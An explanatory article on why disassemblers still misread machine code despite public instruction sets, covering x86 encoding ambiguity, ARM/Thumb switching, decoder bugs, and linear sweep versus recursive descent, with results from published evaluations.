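# Why disassembly remains error-prone even with a documented instruction set

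## What a disassembler must recover and what the instruction set tells it

A disassembler recovers a program's instructions from its compiled form, which is machine code stored as bytes. The processor's maker documents an instruction set, the rules that determine which byte sequences the processor executes as which operations. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, for example, the single byte C3 (in hexadecimal) makes the processor return from the current function. A disassembler applies these rules to a file and prints the result in assembly language, a readable notation with one line per instruction. Work on disassemblers goes back to at least 1980, according to *On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* (2020). They still make mistakes on ordinary programs because the rules, though public and exact, provide only part of the information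 a disassembler needs.

Disassembly interests researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks. Some of them hope to find a complete feature basis, a set of directions in a network's internal activity that each represent one recognisable property. Such a basis would be roughly what an instruction set is to a processor. In disassembly the full instruction set is already known, so researchers can directly study the work that remains.

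### How source code becomes bytes

A chain of tools turns source code, written in a language such as C, into an executable file. The manual of GCC, a widely used compiler, lists four stages: preprocessing, compilation, assembly and linking. The preprocessor inserts shared definitions. The compiler proper translates the result into assembly language, and the assembler turns that into bytes in an object file. The linker then joins the object files, adds library code, and assigns an address to every function and piece of data.

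Compilation discards much of what the programmer wrote. *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (2026) lists variable names, data structures, class hierarchies and the usual shapes of loops and branches among the losses. Optimisation then rearranges what is left, for example by copying a short function into the places that call it or repeating the body of a loop to save jumps. Many different source programs can compile to the same bytes, so nobody can recover a unique original from them. A disassembler has to recover only the instructions, which are all still in the file.

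The file does not record where its instructions are. Engel, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable*, examined which facts survive the build process. The addresses of the program's own functions survive in a symbol table, and the types of its variables survive only in debugging information, which the compiler adds on request. Neither contains the addresses of the individual instructions, so Engel and colleagues had to switch on a special option of the Clang compiler to get them. Information about pointers is often lost too. The assembler does not yet know the final addresses, so it leaves zero bytes in place of an address and adds a relocation, a note that marks those bytes for the linker to fill in. The linker often drops these notes after using them.

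Most vendors then strip the program. The purpose of GNU strip, a standard tool for this, is to "discard symbols and other data from object files" (*strip(1)* manual page). The program runs just as well without its symbol table and debugging information, and *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes removing them as standard practice. Engel and colleagues also mention a commercial motive, since the names of internal functions and variables reveal more than many vendors want to publish. The stripped binary keeps the address where execution starts and the list of outside libraries to load, because the program cannot start without them.

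### One memory for code and data

Stripping would matter less if each byte were marked as code or data. Most later computers descend from the design for a machine called EDVAC that John von Neumann circulated in 1945. It put programs and data in a single memory, but one bit in every 32-bit word flagged the word as program or data. According to Haigh (2013), in *‘Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, von Neumann chose a single memory because he expected his problems to need a very large memory for data and little for programs, and using one set of mechanisms for both made the machine simpler. Godfrey and Hendry, in *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It*, explain that when the machine fetched a word flagged as data while running a program, it loaded the word into the arithmetic unit as a number and went on to the next one.

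A year later, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann stated explicitly in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that one memory could hold both kinds of content "if the machine can in some fashion distinguish a number from an order". They also wanted programs to write computed addresses into their own instructions, so that one sequence of instructions could work on different parts of the memory. This is much easier when instructions are stored as numbers in ordinary memory.

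Today's processors distinguish instructions from data without any flag on the bytes. A register holds the address of the next instruction, and the processor decodes whatever is stored there, so a byte acts as code when execution reaches it. A disassembler working on a file that isn't running has no such register. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) identifies the indistinguishability of code and data in von Neumann machines as a root cause of the difficulty. An executable file marks whole regions as executable, which narrows the search considerably, but those regions can contain data among the instructions.

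### Decoding and disassembly

Decoding means reading the single instruction that begins at a given byte. *Disa* (2025), which describes a machine-learning disassembler, writes it as a function decode(*b*, *i*) that takes the bytes *b* and an offset *i* and returns either one instruction or a failure. For a given processor in a given mode, the instruction set fully determines the result. A disassembler must also decide which offsets to decode at.

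A small program from Engel and colleagues illustrates the difference. It puts the address 0x4007 (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number) into a register and then jumps to the address in that register. The byte right after the jump, at 0x4006, is data with the value 2A. The next byte, at 0x4007, is C3, the return instruction. A tool that keeps decoding after the jump starts at 0x4006 and reads 2A C3 as a valid instruction that subtracts one register from another. Its listing therefore shows the data byte as code and omits the return. The tool has applied the instruction set's rules correctly, since a processor that reached 0x4006 would perform the subtraction, but in this program the processor never reaches that address.

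Engel and colleagues also tested disassembly with the missing facts supplied. While compiling 198 C and C++ programs, they recorded where the instructions were, which values were pointers, where blocks of code began, and how far each variable extended. They attached this record to the stripped programs, disassembled them, reassembled the output and ran the programs' own tests. All but one program passed, and that one failed because the linker had merged two pieces of data in an unusual way that their disassembler did not yet handle. With the record, finding the instructions takes little more than a loop that decodes at each listed address and prints the remaining bytes as data.

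Passing a test suite does not prove that two programs behave alike on every input. Most of these programs were also small, although Engel and colleagues saw no deviations in larger ones such as web servers either. Still, the result shows that decoding was not the obstacle. The record, including the facts about pointers and variables, made the files 27% larger, which gives a rough idea of how much information was missing.

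### The four tasks and who needs them

*SoK*, a study of nine open-source disassemblers by Pang, Yu and colleagues, divides the work into four tasks. The first is to recover the instructions, which in the example above means leaving 2A as data and listing the return. The second is to find the address where each function starts. The third is to rebuild the control-flow graph, a graph of instruction blocks with an edge wherever execution can pass from one to another. The example needs an edge from the jump to 0x4007, and a tool can draw it only by working out what the register holds. That is easy when the previous line sets the register, and much harder when the address comes from a table or a long calculation.

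The last task is symbolization, which means deciding which numbers in a binary are addresses of code or data. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) describes how compilation replaces the programmer's names for functions, variables and labels with offsets, which look like any other numbers. In Engel and colleagues' example, the value 0x4003 stored elsewhere in the file is an ordinary number that happens to match an address inside the function. The distinction matters when someone inserts an instruction, because everything after it moves and every true address must then be corrected without changing the ordinary numbers.

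These tasks depend on one another. A known function start is a safe place to begin decoding, decoded calls reveal more function starts, and a correctly identified pointer may lead to code that nothing else references. An error in one task therefore tends to cause errors in the others.

Not every security tool needs all four. Pang and colleagues sort published security tools into eight kinds. All eight need the instructions and the control-flow graph, and seven need function starts. Only three also need symbolization: tools that search for vulnerabilities, tools that shuffle code layout to hinder attackers, and tools that patch old programs.

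Wijayadi and colleagues describe how a disassembly error can mislead a search for vulnerabilities. An analyst wants to know whether one module of a closed-source program can ever call a sensitive function. The disassembler misses a call, so the control-flow graph built from its output shows no path to the function, and the analysis tool reports the program as safe. The same omission can break a program that someone is trying to harden with control-flow integrity, a defence that adds checks so that execution can move only to approved targets. If the sensitive function is missing from the approved list, a legitimate call to it crashes the program.

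Owners of old software may also have to work from the program's bytes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Bit Left Behind*, mention organisations whose compiler no longer works, and others that have kept several versions of the source and cannot tell which one produced the program in use. Such an owner may want to add modern protections, or to translate the program for another processor because the original hardware is going out of production. If the recovered control-flow graph is missing an edge, the altered program runs correctly until execution reaches that edge and then fails, possibly long after testing has finished.

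Some tools limit the damage by changing little of the program. *SCRIBE* (2026) presents a method for replacing single functions that leaves all other functions and data in place, since moving them would break references to them. A tool that translates a whole program to another processor cannot leave the rest untouched. Earlier translators mostly separated code from data with heuristics, which are rules based on common patterns and do not guarantee correctness. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) points to computed jumps as where these heuristics cause the most trouble.

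### Precision and recall

Researchers score a disassembler by comparing its output with ground truth, a record of the correct answers. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the tool reports. Suppose a program contains 1,000 instructions and a tool reports 960, of which 950 are right. Its precision is 950/960, or about 99%, because ten of the reported instructions are false. Its recall is 950/1,000, or 95%, because it missed fifty instructions.

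A tool can easily reach 100% on either precision or recall alone. A tool that decodes at every one of the 4,000 offsets cannot miss a true instruction, as *Disa* points out, so its recall is perfect. But if 3,000 of those offsets yield a valid instruction, its precision is only 33%. A tool that reports only the instruction at the program's starting address has perfect precision but is useless. Borrowing terms from logic, Wijayadi and colleagues call a disassembly sound if it contains no wrong instructions and complete if it misses no right ones. On Linux programs compiled with heavy optimisation, Pang and colleagues measured an average recall of 99.95% for objdump, a simple GNU tool, and 93.63% for Ghidra, a far more elaborate one from the US National Security Agency. Average precision was at least 99.95% for both.

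### Two meanings of "code"

A score of this kind depends on what counts as a true instruction. "Code" can mean the bytes that the compiler emitted as instructions or the bytes that some execution of the program can reach. These usually cover the same bytes. Pang and colleagues use roughly the first meaning, but also include instructions that a developer wrote by hand.

A function that the program never calls is code in the first sense only. So is much of the padding that compilers insert to make functions start at round addresses, because it consists of valid do-nothing instructions that never run. Researchers who share the first definition still treat padding differently. Pang and colleagues leave it out of their scores, while *On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* includes it in the record of correct answers.

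The opposite mismatch also occurs. The same 2020 paper found that Intel's compiler wrote a do-nothing instruction into its assembly output as a raw byte value, in the notation meant for data. The compiler's listing therefore marked those bytes as data, although the processor can execute them. A disassembler that correctly reported the instruction would have been penalized, so the paper adds a category of optional instructions to its ground truth. A jump into the middle of an emitted instruction also makes the processor execute an instruction that appears in no listing.

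If code means the instructions a compiler emitted, the evidence is the compiler's record, which covers the whole program, including parts that rarely run, but exists only for programs that the researcher can build from source. Wijayadi and colleagues start from the other meaning, the instructions that can execute. They run the finished binary and record which instructions the processor executes. Every instruction in that trace is code, so a disassembler that misses one has made an error, and showing this doesn't require the source. An instruction missing from the trace may still be code, because another input might take the program down another path, and no general procedure can determine which paths are possible in every program. Someone who translates or hardens a program needs all the reachable instructions, but most published scores measure agreement with what a compiler emitted.

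## How x86 bytes become instructions, and why one byte string has several readings

The starting byte matters on x86 because instructions vary in length from one to 15 bytes, and nothing in the file separates one from the next. A disassembler finds where an instruction ends by decoding it, and the next one normally starts there. One mistake can therefore make the disassembler start later instructions at the wrong bytes.

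### The six fields of an instruction

An instruction on x86-64, the 64-bit version of x86, has up to six fields in a fixed order. OSDev Wiki's *X86-64 Instruction Encoding* lists them as prefixes, opcode, ModRM, SIB, displacement and immediate. Every instruction has an opcode, which selects the operation, and the other fields appear only when needed. The nine bytes 48 81 44 8B 10 78 56 34 12 use all six fields to add a constant to a number in memory, at an address that depends on the registers rbx and rcx.

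| Field | Bytes here | Effect here |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 48 | Work on 64 bits instead of 32 |
| Opcode | 81 | Combine an operand with a constant |
| ModRM | 44 | Add; the operand is in memory; a SIB byte and a one-byte displacement follow |
| SIB | 8B | Form the address from rbx plus four times rcx |
| Displacement | 10 | Move the address up by 16 |
| Immediate | 78 56 34 12 | Supply the constant 0x12345678, lowest byte first |

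The ModRM byte strongly affects the instruction's length. In binary, 44 is 01 000 100. The leading 01 means the operand is in memory, with a one-byte displacement. The middle three bits often name a register, but with opcode 81 they select one of eight operations, and 000 is addition. The final 100 means a SIB (scale, index, base) byte follows. If the leading bits were 10, the displacement would take four bytes and the whole instruction 12. If they were 11, the operand would be a register, and the instruction would be seven bytes long because it would have no SIB byte or displacement.

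Prefixes can change the length too. With 66 in place of 48, the same instruction works on 16 bits, and its constant shrinks from four bytes to two. A prefix can also change the operation. In *N-version Disassembly*, Paleari, Martignoni and colleagues give the example of F3. In F3 AE, it makes the processor repeat a search through a string, but in F3 0F E6, it is part of the code for converting integers to floating-point numbers. A decoder therefore cannot interpret F3 until it has examined the bytes that follow. They conclude that even finding an instruction's length requires decoding the entire format.

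The processor's mode matters as well. In 32-bit code, 48 is a complete instruction that subtracts one from the register eax.

The same operation can also have more than one encoding. Woodruff, Carroll and Peters (2021), in *Differential Analysis of X86-64 Instruction Decoders*, show that 89 D8 and 8B C3 both copy ebx into eax. A decoder must accept both, and someone who reassembles a correct listing may get bytes that differ from the original.

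### Five bytes, five readings

Take the bytes B8 01 C3 90 90. A decoder can start at any of the five, and every start gives valid instructions.

| Starting offset | Instructions |
|---|---|
| 0 | mov eax, 0x9090C301 |
| 1 | add ebx, eax; nop; nop |
| 2 | ret; nop; nop |
| 3 | nop; nop |
| 4 | nop |

From offset 0, the opcode B8 loads a four-byte constant into eax, so the remaining four bytes are that constant. From offset 1, the opcode 01 adds one operand to another, and the ModRM byte after it, C3 (binary 11 000 011), specifies ebx and eax as the operands. From offset 2, C3 is itself an opcode, the return instruction. The byte 90 is nop, which does nothing.

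If the first two bytes are data and the real code starts at offset 2, a disassembler that starts decoding at offset 0 lists a harmless load instruction where the function actually returns.

An earlier byte can change the result again. With 48 in front of B8, the constant is eight bytes long, so it includes the four bytes after the example. With 66 in front, the constant is two bytes long and the two nops become separate instructions.

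### Why a wrong start rarely shows

On x86, decoding from the wrong starting byte usually produces valid instructions, so a disassembler can't rely on invalid ones to detect its mistakes. When Paleari and colleagues gave random byte strings to a processor in 32-bit mode, about 75% began with an instruction it could execute. The share may differ in 64-bit mode, which drops some of the old one-byte opcodes.

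The format is dense because most one-byte opcodes have a meaning and most values of the ModRM and SIB bytes are usable. Displacements and immediates can take any value. In the nine-byte addition above, any values in the last five bytes would still give a valid instruction.

If each wrong instruction has a 75% chance of being valid, two in a row would both be valid about 56% of the time. Ten in a row would all be valid only about 6% of the time, so an invalid instruction would probably reveal that a long stretch of random bytes is data. Data in real programs is less random. Two zero bytes encode a valid instruction that adds to memory, so a block of zeros decodes as a series of additions. In ordinary text, the codes for the lower-case letters p to z are also the opcodes of conditional jumps.

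An invalid instruction also appears only after the mistake, perhaps well after it. Finding one shows that something went wrong, but the tool still has to determine which earlier byte was the wrong place to start.

### Falling back into step

All five readings in the table end after the fifth byte. If a real instruction starts at the sixth, every reading continues with it, because decoding depends only on the bytes from that point on. This tendency of a misaligned reading to realign with the real instructions is called resynchronization.

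Linn and Debray (2003), in *Obfuscation of Executable Code to Improve Resistance to Static Disassembly*, illustrate this with three instructions from 32-bit code: 8B 44 24 04, which loads a value from memory; 03 44 24 0C, which adds another value to it; and 83 E8 06, which subtracts six. A decoder that starts one byte late produces two false instructions before reaching the real addition. If it starts two bytes late, it produces only one false instruction first. If it starts three bytes late, it joins the last byte of the load to the first byte of the addition, produces three false instructions, and misses the addition, resuming correct decoding only at the subtraction.

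Linn and Debray found that in practice a disassembler usually recovered quickly from an error, often within one or two instructions, which they had not expected.

A rough calculation gives similar results. Suppose one byte in four begins a real instruction, as in the earlier example of 1,000 instructions in 4,000 bytes, and false instructions end at random places. Each false instruction then has a one-in-four chance of ending where a real one begins. About 44% of misreadings would last no more than two instructions, and about 94% no more than ten. Real code is not random, so these percentages are only a guide, but they suggest that most misreadings are short and a few last much longer. Even when Linn and Debray inserted bytes chosen to delay recovery, the disassembler typically recovered before the next possible insertion point, which was on average about 30 instructions later.

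Quick recovery keeps one error from ruining a whole listing. This especially helps linear sweep, which decodes one instruction after another without checking where jumps lead. But losing even one instruction can matter a great deal. In the small program from Engel and colleagues, the misreading lasted for exactly one instruction and hid the return instruction.

False instructions can be just as harmful. Wijayadi and colleagues wrote a short piece of assembly with data among its instructions and ran five disassemblers on it. Objdump and angr, an open-source analysis framework, lost track of where instructions began and output a return instruction that the program did not contain. An analysis tool that relied on this output would end the function too early. Ghidra, the open-source radare2 and the commercial IDA Pro handled this example correctly.

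A disassembler also cannot realign with the real instruction boundaries while it is still reading data. If a function contains a 400-byte table, a linear sweep may list false instructions for the whole table and then misread some of the code that follows. Once it realigns, the listing looks normal again, and nothing marks where it went wrong.

### Instructions that really overlap

Occasionally a program uses two readings of the same bytes, whereas in the cases so far the processor uses only one. *Analyzing and Securing Binaries Through Static Disassembly* (Andriesse, 2017) includes an example of such overlapping instructions from version 2.22 of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

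Glibc's hand-written assembly uses such an overlap when it updates a value that several threads may share. It makes the update with cmpxchg, a compare-and-exchange instruction. A lock prefix, the byte F0, makes the instruction safe when threads run at the same time, but also slower. The code therefore checks whether the program has only one thread. If so, it jumps past F0 and runs the instruction without the lock. Otherwise it runs the locked version. Both versions are real instructions, and they share every byte except F0.

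A listing that assigns each byte to a single instruction has to leave out one of the two overlapping instructions. If it keeps the one with the lock prefix, the jump appears to land in the middle of an instruction. A reader can work out what happens, but a tool that rewrites the program has to preserve both entry points.

Such cases seldom occur in ordinary x86 software. *An Empirical Study on ARM Disassembly Tools* quotes an earlier study by Andriesse and others that called overlapping code "very rare". Compilers normally place jump targets at the start of instructions, so the exceptions come mainly from handwritten assembly. A disassembler can reasonably assume that instructions in most compiled code do not overlap, but the glibc example shows that even a widely used library can break this assumption.

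### Fixed-length code on ARM and MIPS

Many other processors use instructions of a fixed size. In the original 32-bit ARM and MIPS instruction sets, every instruction is four bytes long and starts at an address divisible by four. A decoder that starts at such an address always stays aligned with the instruction boundaries. If it decodes four bytes of data as code, it lists one false instruction and then decodes the next four bytes correctly.

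A disassembler still has to tell code from data when instructions have a fixed size, and on ARM the fixed size makes this harder in one respect. A four-byte instruction cannot hold both an opcode and a four-byte constant, so ARM compilers often put such constants in literal pools, small blocks of data near the code that uses them. MIPS compilers commonly build a constant with two instructions that each supply half of it, which leaves less data among the instructions.

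Jiang and colleagues show how radare2 handled one of these blocks. A function's return instruction was followed by a table of constants for MD5, a common checksum algorithm. Radare2 kept decoding past the return, marking three of the first five constants as invalid and listing the other two as instructions that store registers to memory. An earlier instruction in the function loaded the first constant from its address, so the tool could have recognised it as data by checking which addresses the code reads.

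Most 32-bit ARM processors support both the ARM instruction set and Thumb, a more compact set with two-byte instructions and, in later versions, some four-byte ones. A program can switch between the two as it runs. Some jumps always switch, while for others the lowest bit of the target address selects the set, with 0 for ARM and 1 for Thumb. If the program computes that address while running, a disassembler may be unable to determine which set applies. Some MIPS processors have compact instruction sets that work in a similar way.

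In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the commercial disassembler Hopper decoded a block of Thumb code as ARM, probably because the program reached the block only through an indirect jump. Hopper decoded the first four bytes, 22 4B D4 E7, as one instruction that loads a byte from memory. In Thumb, they are two instructions, one that loads a constant from a literal pool and one that jumps backwards. Both readings are valid and Hopper started at the right address, but its listing omits the jump.

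To measure how often such errors occur, Jiang and colleagues built 1,896 ARM programs, including standard benchmarks, parts of Android, and router software. They obfuscated 248 of the programs. ARM compilers mark in the symbol table wherever ARM code, Thumb code or data begins, and the researchers used these markers as ground truth. They then stripped the symbols from the programs and ran eight tools on them. A tool had to get both the position and the instruction set right.

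| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| IDA Pro | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Hopper | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Binary Ninja | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Ghidra | 95.4% | 82.8% |
| angr | 88.6% | 79.7% |
| radare2 | 74.9% | 83.7% |
| objdump | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| BAP | 56.5% | 27.7% |

The three commercial tools, IDA Pro, Hopper and Binary Ninja, had the highest precision and recall. BAP, an academic analysis platform, did badly, partly because it decodes only inside functions it has already recognised. Its developers also confirmed that it could not handle Thumb programs.

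Pang and colleagues measured objdump's average recall at 99.95% on optimised x86 programs for Linux. In a separate study of ARM programs, it found only 75% of the instructions, although ARM's instruction lengths are much simpler. Objdump decoded each stripped program as ARM code from start to end, so it misread both the Thumb code and the literal pools. The two studies used different programs and scoring rules, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Compilers for x86 on Linux put very little data among the instructions, and x86 programs do not switch between two instruction sets as ARM programs do. How a compiler arranges a program can therefore affect disassembly accuracy more than whether its instructions have a fixed length.

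Other comparisons in the study also suggest that Thumb code is harder to disassemble. Most tools scored lower on programs compiled for Thumb. They did better on the router software, which contained no Thumb programs, than on the Android software, where about 80% of the programs used it. Whether the compiler optimised for speed or size made little difference, and for most tools the choice of compiler barely affected instruction recovery.

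Thumb also makes functions harder to find. In older Thumb code, the ordinary jump instruction reaches only about 2 KB in either direction, so compilers often use BL for longer jumps. BL reaches about 4 MB, but it is also the instruction for calling a function, so a tool that treats every BL as a call reports functions that don't exist. Nucleus, a method that relies on recognising calls, had precision and recall below 12% in an initial test on Thumb programs. Later ARM processors allow ordinary jumps of up to 16 MB, and the tools found function starts with higher precision in programs compiled for them.

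These figures date from 2020, and the developers of Binary Ninja, Hopper and angr released updates after the researchers reported failures. The study covered only 32-bit programs. Jiang and colleagues expect 64-bit ARM code to be easier to disassemble, since it doesn't mix two-byte and four-byte instructions.

### When decoders give different answers

Even with the right starting byte and mode, a decoder can decode an instruction incorrectly, because the x86 rules are long enough that programmers make mistakes implementing them. The open-source x86 disassemblers that Paleari and colleagues examined in 2010 had about 9,000 lines of code on average. A disassembler for SPARC, which has a simpler instruction set, had less than a third of that.

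Paleari and colleagues tested eight x86 disassemblers against a real processor. A processor does not show how it decodes an instruction, so they inferred the instruction's length from memory errors. They placed the first byte of a string at the end of an executable block of memory and the rest in the next block, which the processor was not allowed to access. If the instruction was longer than one byte, the processor tried to fetch the next byte and raised an error at the start of the inaccessible block. They then moved one more byte into the executable block and repeated the test until this error stopped, which gave them the length. A different error identified invalid instructions. Similar experiments revealed the types of the operands. When several answers remained possible, they favoured the one on which most disassemblers agreed.

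Paleari and colleagues found errors in all eight disassemblers using about 60,000 test strings. XED, Intel's own decoder, was the most accurate overall, but it accepted 8E 0B as an instruction that loads the cs register, even though a side note in Intel's manual rules this out. The processor also executed DB E0, which the manual did not mention. The decoder in Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely, gave wrong results for 8,232 strings. Paleari and colleagues suspect that its developers paid little attention to operands because the system needed only the opcodes.

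Many of the errors involved unusual combinations of prefixes or less common extensions of the instruction set, while all eight tools typically decoded general-purpose instructions correctly. But the tools also made mistakes on ordinary software. When the researchers ran Windows Media Player 9 one instruction at a time and gave the executed bytes to the disassemblers, each one decoded some of the instructions incorrectly. Libopcodes, for example, split the two-byte instruction 66 9D in two.

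Woodruff and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2021 with a tool called Mishegos. The roughly 4.3 billion possible four-byte ARM instructions can all be tested. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, and there are about 1.3 × 10³⁶ strings of that length, too many to test. Mishegos therefore builds strings of up to 26 bytes from likely prefixes and opcodes, filling the other fields at random. It then slides a 15-byte window along each string, so later inputs look less and less like normal instructions.

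In four hours, seven decoders processed about 39.7 million distinct inputs. At least one decoder disagreed with the others about whether an input was valid in 15.4 million cases. The decoders gave different lengths for 3.4 million inputs, which is more dangerous because a wrong length can make a disassembler start decoding the following instructions at the wrong byte. Libopcodes accounted for more than half of the differences of both kinds.

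When decoders disagree, the one in the minority is sometimes right. Woodruff and colleagues, who had no processor to settle disputes, found 58,808 cases in which XED accepted an instruction that most of the other high-quality decoders rejected. XED was right in all of them. In the opposite direction, 100 differences came from three instructions that XED mishandled.

The correct length of an instruction sometimes depends on who made the processor. Most of the decoders read 66 E8 0F 38 EE 9C as a six-byte call, but one, Capstone, read a four-byte call. In 64-bit mode, Intel's processors ignore the prefix 66 on this kind of call, while AMD's obey it and expect a shorter address.

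These totals are a poor guide to how often decoders fail on compiled programs, because Mishegos is designed to produce strange inputs, many of them nearly identical. Libopcodes, the decoder inside objdump, makes many errors on unusual byte strings, yet objdump missed almost nothing in Pang and colleagues' optimised Linux programs. Those errors evidently have little effect on the instructions that compilers normally produce.

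## Linear sweep and recursive descent

Most disassemblers use one of two methods to choose where to decode. Linear sweep decodes one instruction after another from the start of a region to its end. Recursive descent starts at addresses known to hold code and follows the jumps and calls it finds there.

In *Disassembly of Executable Code Revisited* (2002), Schwarz, Debray and Andrews described linear sweep and recursive descent together and gave pseudocode for the second, which they called recursive traversal. Neither method was new. Objdump and OM, a program optimiser from 1993, already used linear sweep. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 1995 article on decompilation by Cifuentes and Gough as an early use of recursive traversal.

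### The two procedures

Linear sweep takes the bytes of an executable region as input. The only thing it has to remember is the current address.

1. Set the current address to the start of the region.
2. Decode the instruction at the current address and add it to the list.
3. Move the current address forward by the instruction's length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the current address passes the end of the region.

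The output is a list of non-overlapping instructions in address order. The procedure has no step for bytes that don't decode, so each tool adds its own.

Recursive descent takes the same bytes and a set of addresses known to hold code. For an ordinary program, this set may contain only the entry point, while a shared library also records the start address of each function it offers to other programs. The method keeps a list of addresses to explore and a record of those already decoded.

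1. Put the known code addresses on the list.
2. Take an address off the list. If the list is empty, stop.
3. If the address lies outside the region or is already in the record, go back to step 2. Otherwise decode the instruction there and record it.
4. If the instruction is not a jump, call or return, move to the address right after it and repeat step 3.
5. If it is a jump or call, add every target the tool can work out to the list. After a call or a conditional jump, also add the address of the next instruction. Then go back to step 2.

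A return adds nothing to the list. The tool outputs a set of instructions and the edges it followed between them, which make up much of the control-flow graph. Because the record holds starting addresses, the set can include overlapping instructions, such as both versions of glibc's compare-and-exchange.

### Eight bytes, two results

The bytes EB 01 E8 31 C0 FF C0 C3 form a small program with one byte of data in it, E8. The first two bytes are a jump that skips the data byte. The program then sets eax to zero, adds one and returns.

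| Offset | Bytes | True program | Linear sweep | Recursive descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | EB 01 | jmp to offset 3 | jmp to offset 3 | jmp to offset 3 |
| 2 | E8 | data | call, five bytes long | not decoded |
| 3 | 31 C0 | xor eax, eax | part of the call | xor eax, eax |
| 5 | FF C0 | inc eax | part of the call | inc eax |
| 7 | C3 | ret | ret | ret |

Linear sweep goes wrong at offset 2, where it decodes the byte E8 as the opcode for a call with a four-byte displacement. This false call takes up the next four bytes and hides two real instructions. It happens to end where the return begins, so the sweep decodes the return correctly. The sweep reports three instructions, two of which are among the four real ones, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 50%. Recursive descent follows the jump to offset 3 and decodes all four instructions correctly.

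EB 01 could be replaced with FF E0, which jumps to the address in register rax. If other code has put the address of offset 3 there, the program still does the same thing, and linear sweep makes the same mistake as before. Recursive descent decodes the jump, has no target to add to its list, and stops. Its output is correct but includes only one of the four instructions.

### Where linear sweep fails

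Linear sweep assumes that instructions fill the whole region, each starting where the last one ended. Data and some kinds of padding break this assumption. Pang and colleagues tested 3,788 programs for *SoK* and found padding among the code in all of them and jump tables among the code in 426. They traced 72% of objdump's false instructions to padding and the rest to data.

Schwarz and colleagues found an error in objdump's disassembly of strrchr, a C library function that finds the last occurrence of a character in a string. Three zero bytes follow a jump in the function, apparently to align the start of a loop. Objdump's linear sweep decoded the first two zeros as an addition. It decoded the third zero and the first five bytes of the loop as another addition, which hid the loop's first instruction and ended partway through the second. A later jump back to the top of the loop then seemed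 to land inside an instruction. Recursive descent avoids the problem because no path through the function reaches the zeros. Linear sweep would also have avoided it if the programmer had padded with nops.

### Where recursive descent fails

Recursive descent relies on knowing where each jump and call can lead. If it misses a target, it also misses any code reachable only through that target. Without heuristics to find more starting points, the recursive tools in Pang and colleagues' tests missed about half the code on average.

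Recursive traversal can also go wrong by accepting too many possible jump targets. In mpn_add_n, a library routine for adding large numbers, one jump goes to the address 0x80b1d95 plus nine times the value in a register. The register is never zero at that point, so execution never goes to 0x80b1d95 itself. But the version of recursive traversal that Schwarz and colleagues tested tried to include every possible target, so it accepted nearly any code address that appeared inside the function. It therefore began decoding at 0x80b1d95, the second byte of a four-byte instruction.

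Calls cause a less obvious failure because step 5 assumes that a called function eventually returns to the next instruction. Functions such as exit, which ends the program, never return, so a compiler has no reason to put code after a call to them. The next bytes may be padding, data or the start of an unrelated function. In one of Pang and colleagues' examples, the disassembler continued past such a call and through the padding, then treated the next function as part of the one before. It decoded the next function's instructions correctly but missed its starting address. When data follows the call, the disassembler also produces false instructions.

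Zhang and Sekar wrote in *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries* (2013) that programs seldom violate this assumption unless someone has obfuscated them. Pang and colleagues found functions that never return in 3,712 of their 3,788 programs. Undetected functions of this kind caused 65% of Ghidra's false instructions and 40% of those from Dyninst, another open-source tool. Both tools produced few false instructions overall, with average precision above 99.8%.

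To reduce these errors, most recursive tools start with a list of library functions known never to return and then look for others. Some mark a function as non-returning if it contains no return instruction. Ghidra also does so if the bytes after at least three calls to the function lead into data or another function. If a function is wrongly marked, the tool may ignore real code after every call to it. angr's *Control-flow Graph Recovery (CFG)* guide describes another approach, in which angr first treats each function as returning and adds a provisional edge to the instruction after the call. It removes the edge if its analysis shows that the function does not return.

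### Repairing a linear sweep

Objdump has the simplest repair for an invalid opcode, which is to mark the byte as bad and continue from the next one. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a table of constants for the AES cipher follows a function's return instruction and begins with the bytes C6 63 63 A5. C6 didn't start a valid instruction there, so objdump skipped it and decoded 63 63 A5 as an instruction that loads a value from memory. The invalid byte was good evidence that the sweep had reached data, but objdump used it only to decide where to resume decoding. This rule rarely omits real code, but it leaves the rest of the table in the listing as false instructions.

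Zhang and Sekar use such evidence to look for the whole block of data. Their method runs a linear sweep and then checks for three signs of error: an invalid opcode, a direct jump or call to an address outside the program or library, and a direct jump or call into the middle of an instruction. It then searches backwards from the faulty instruction for the nearest one that always sends execution elsewhere, such as a return or an unconditional jump. Execution can't simply continue past that instruction, so data may begin right after it. They assume the data ends at the next address that an indirect jump or call might use. The method marks everything in between as a gap and sweeps the program again, repeating the process if errors remain.

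In the original eight-byte program, the false call fails two of the checks. The jump at offset 0 lands in the middle of the call, and the call's target lies about a billion bytes before the program. Searching backwards from the call leads to the jump, which correctly starts the gap at offset 2. The gap should end at offset 3, but only a direct jump leads there, so the rule for finding the end skips it. The repair removes the false call but does not recover the two instructions it hid. An analysis that accepts more addresses as possible indirect targets would make gaps shorter and save more code, but some of those addresses would lie inside data, and the sweep would start decoding there.

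Zhang and Sekar's method became part of a tool called PSI. The public version differs a little from the original method in that it replaces the padding before an error with nops and runs the sweep again. Pang and colleagues tried it on 971 32-bit Linux programs, in which linear sweep made more than 10,000 errors. PSI detected 32% of them, mostly through invalid opcodes, but couldn't fix even these because it accepted only a narrow range of padding patterns.

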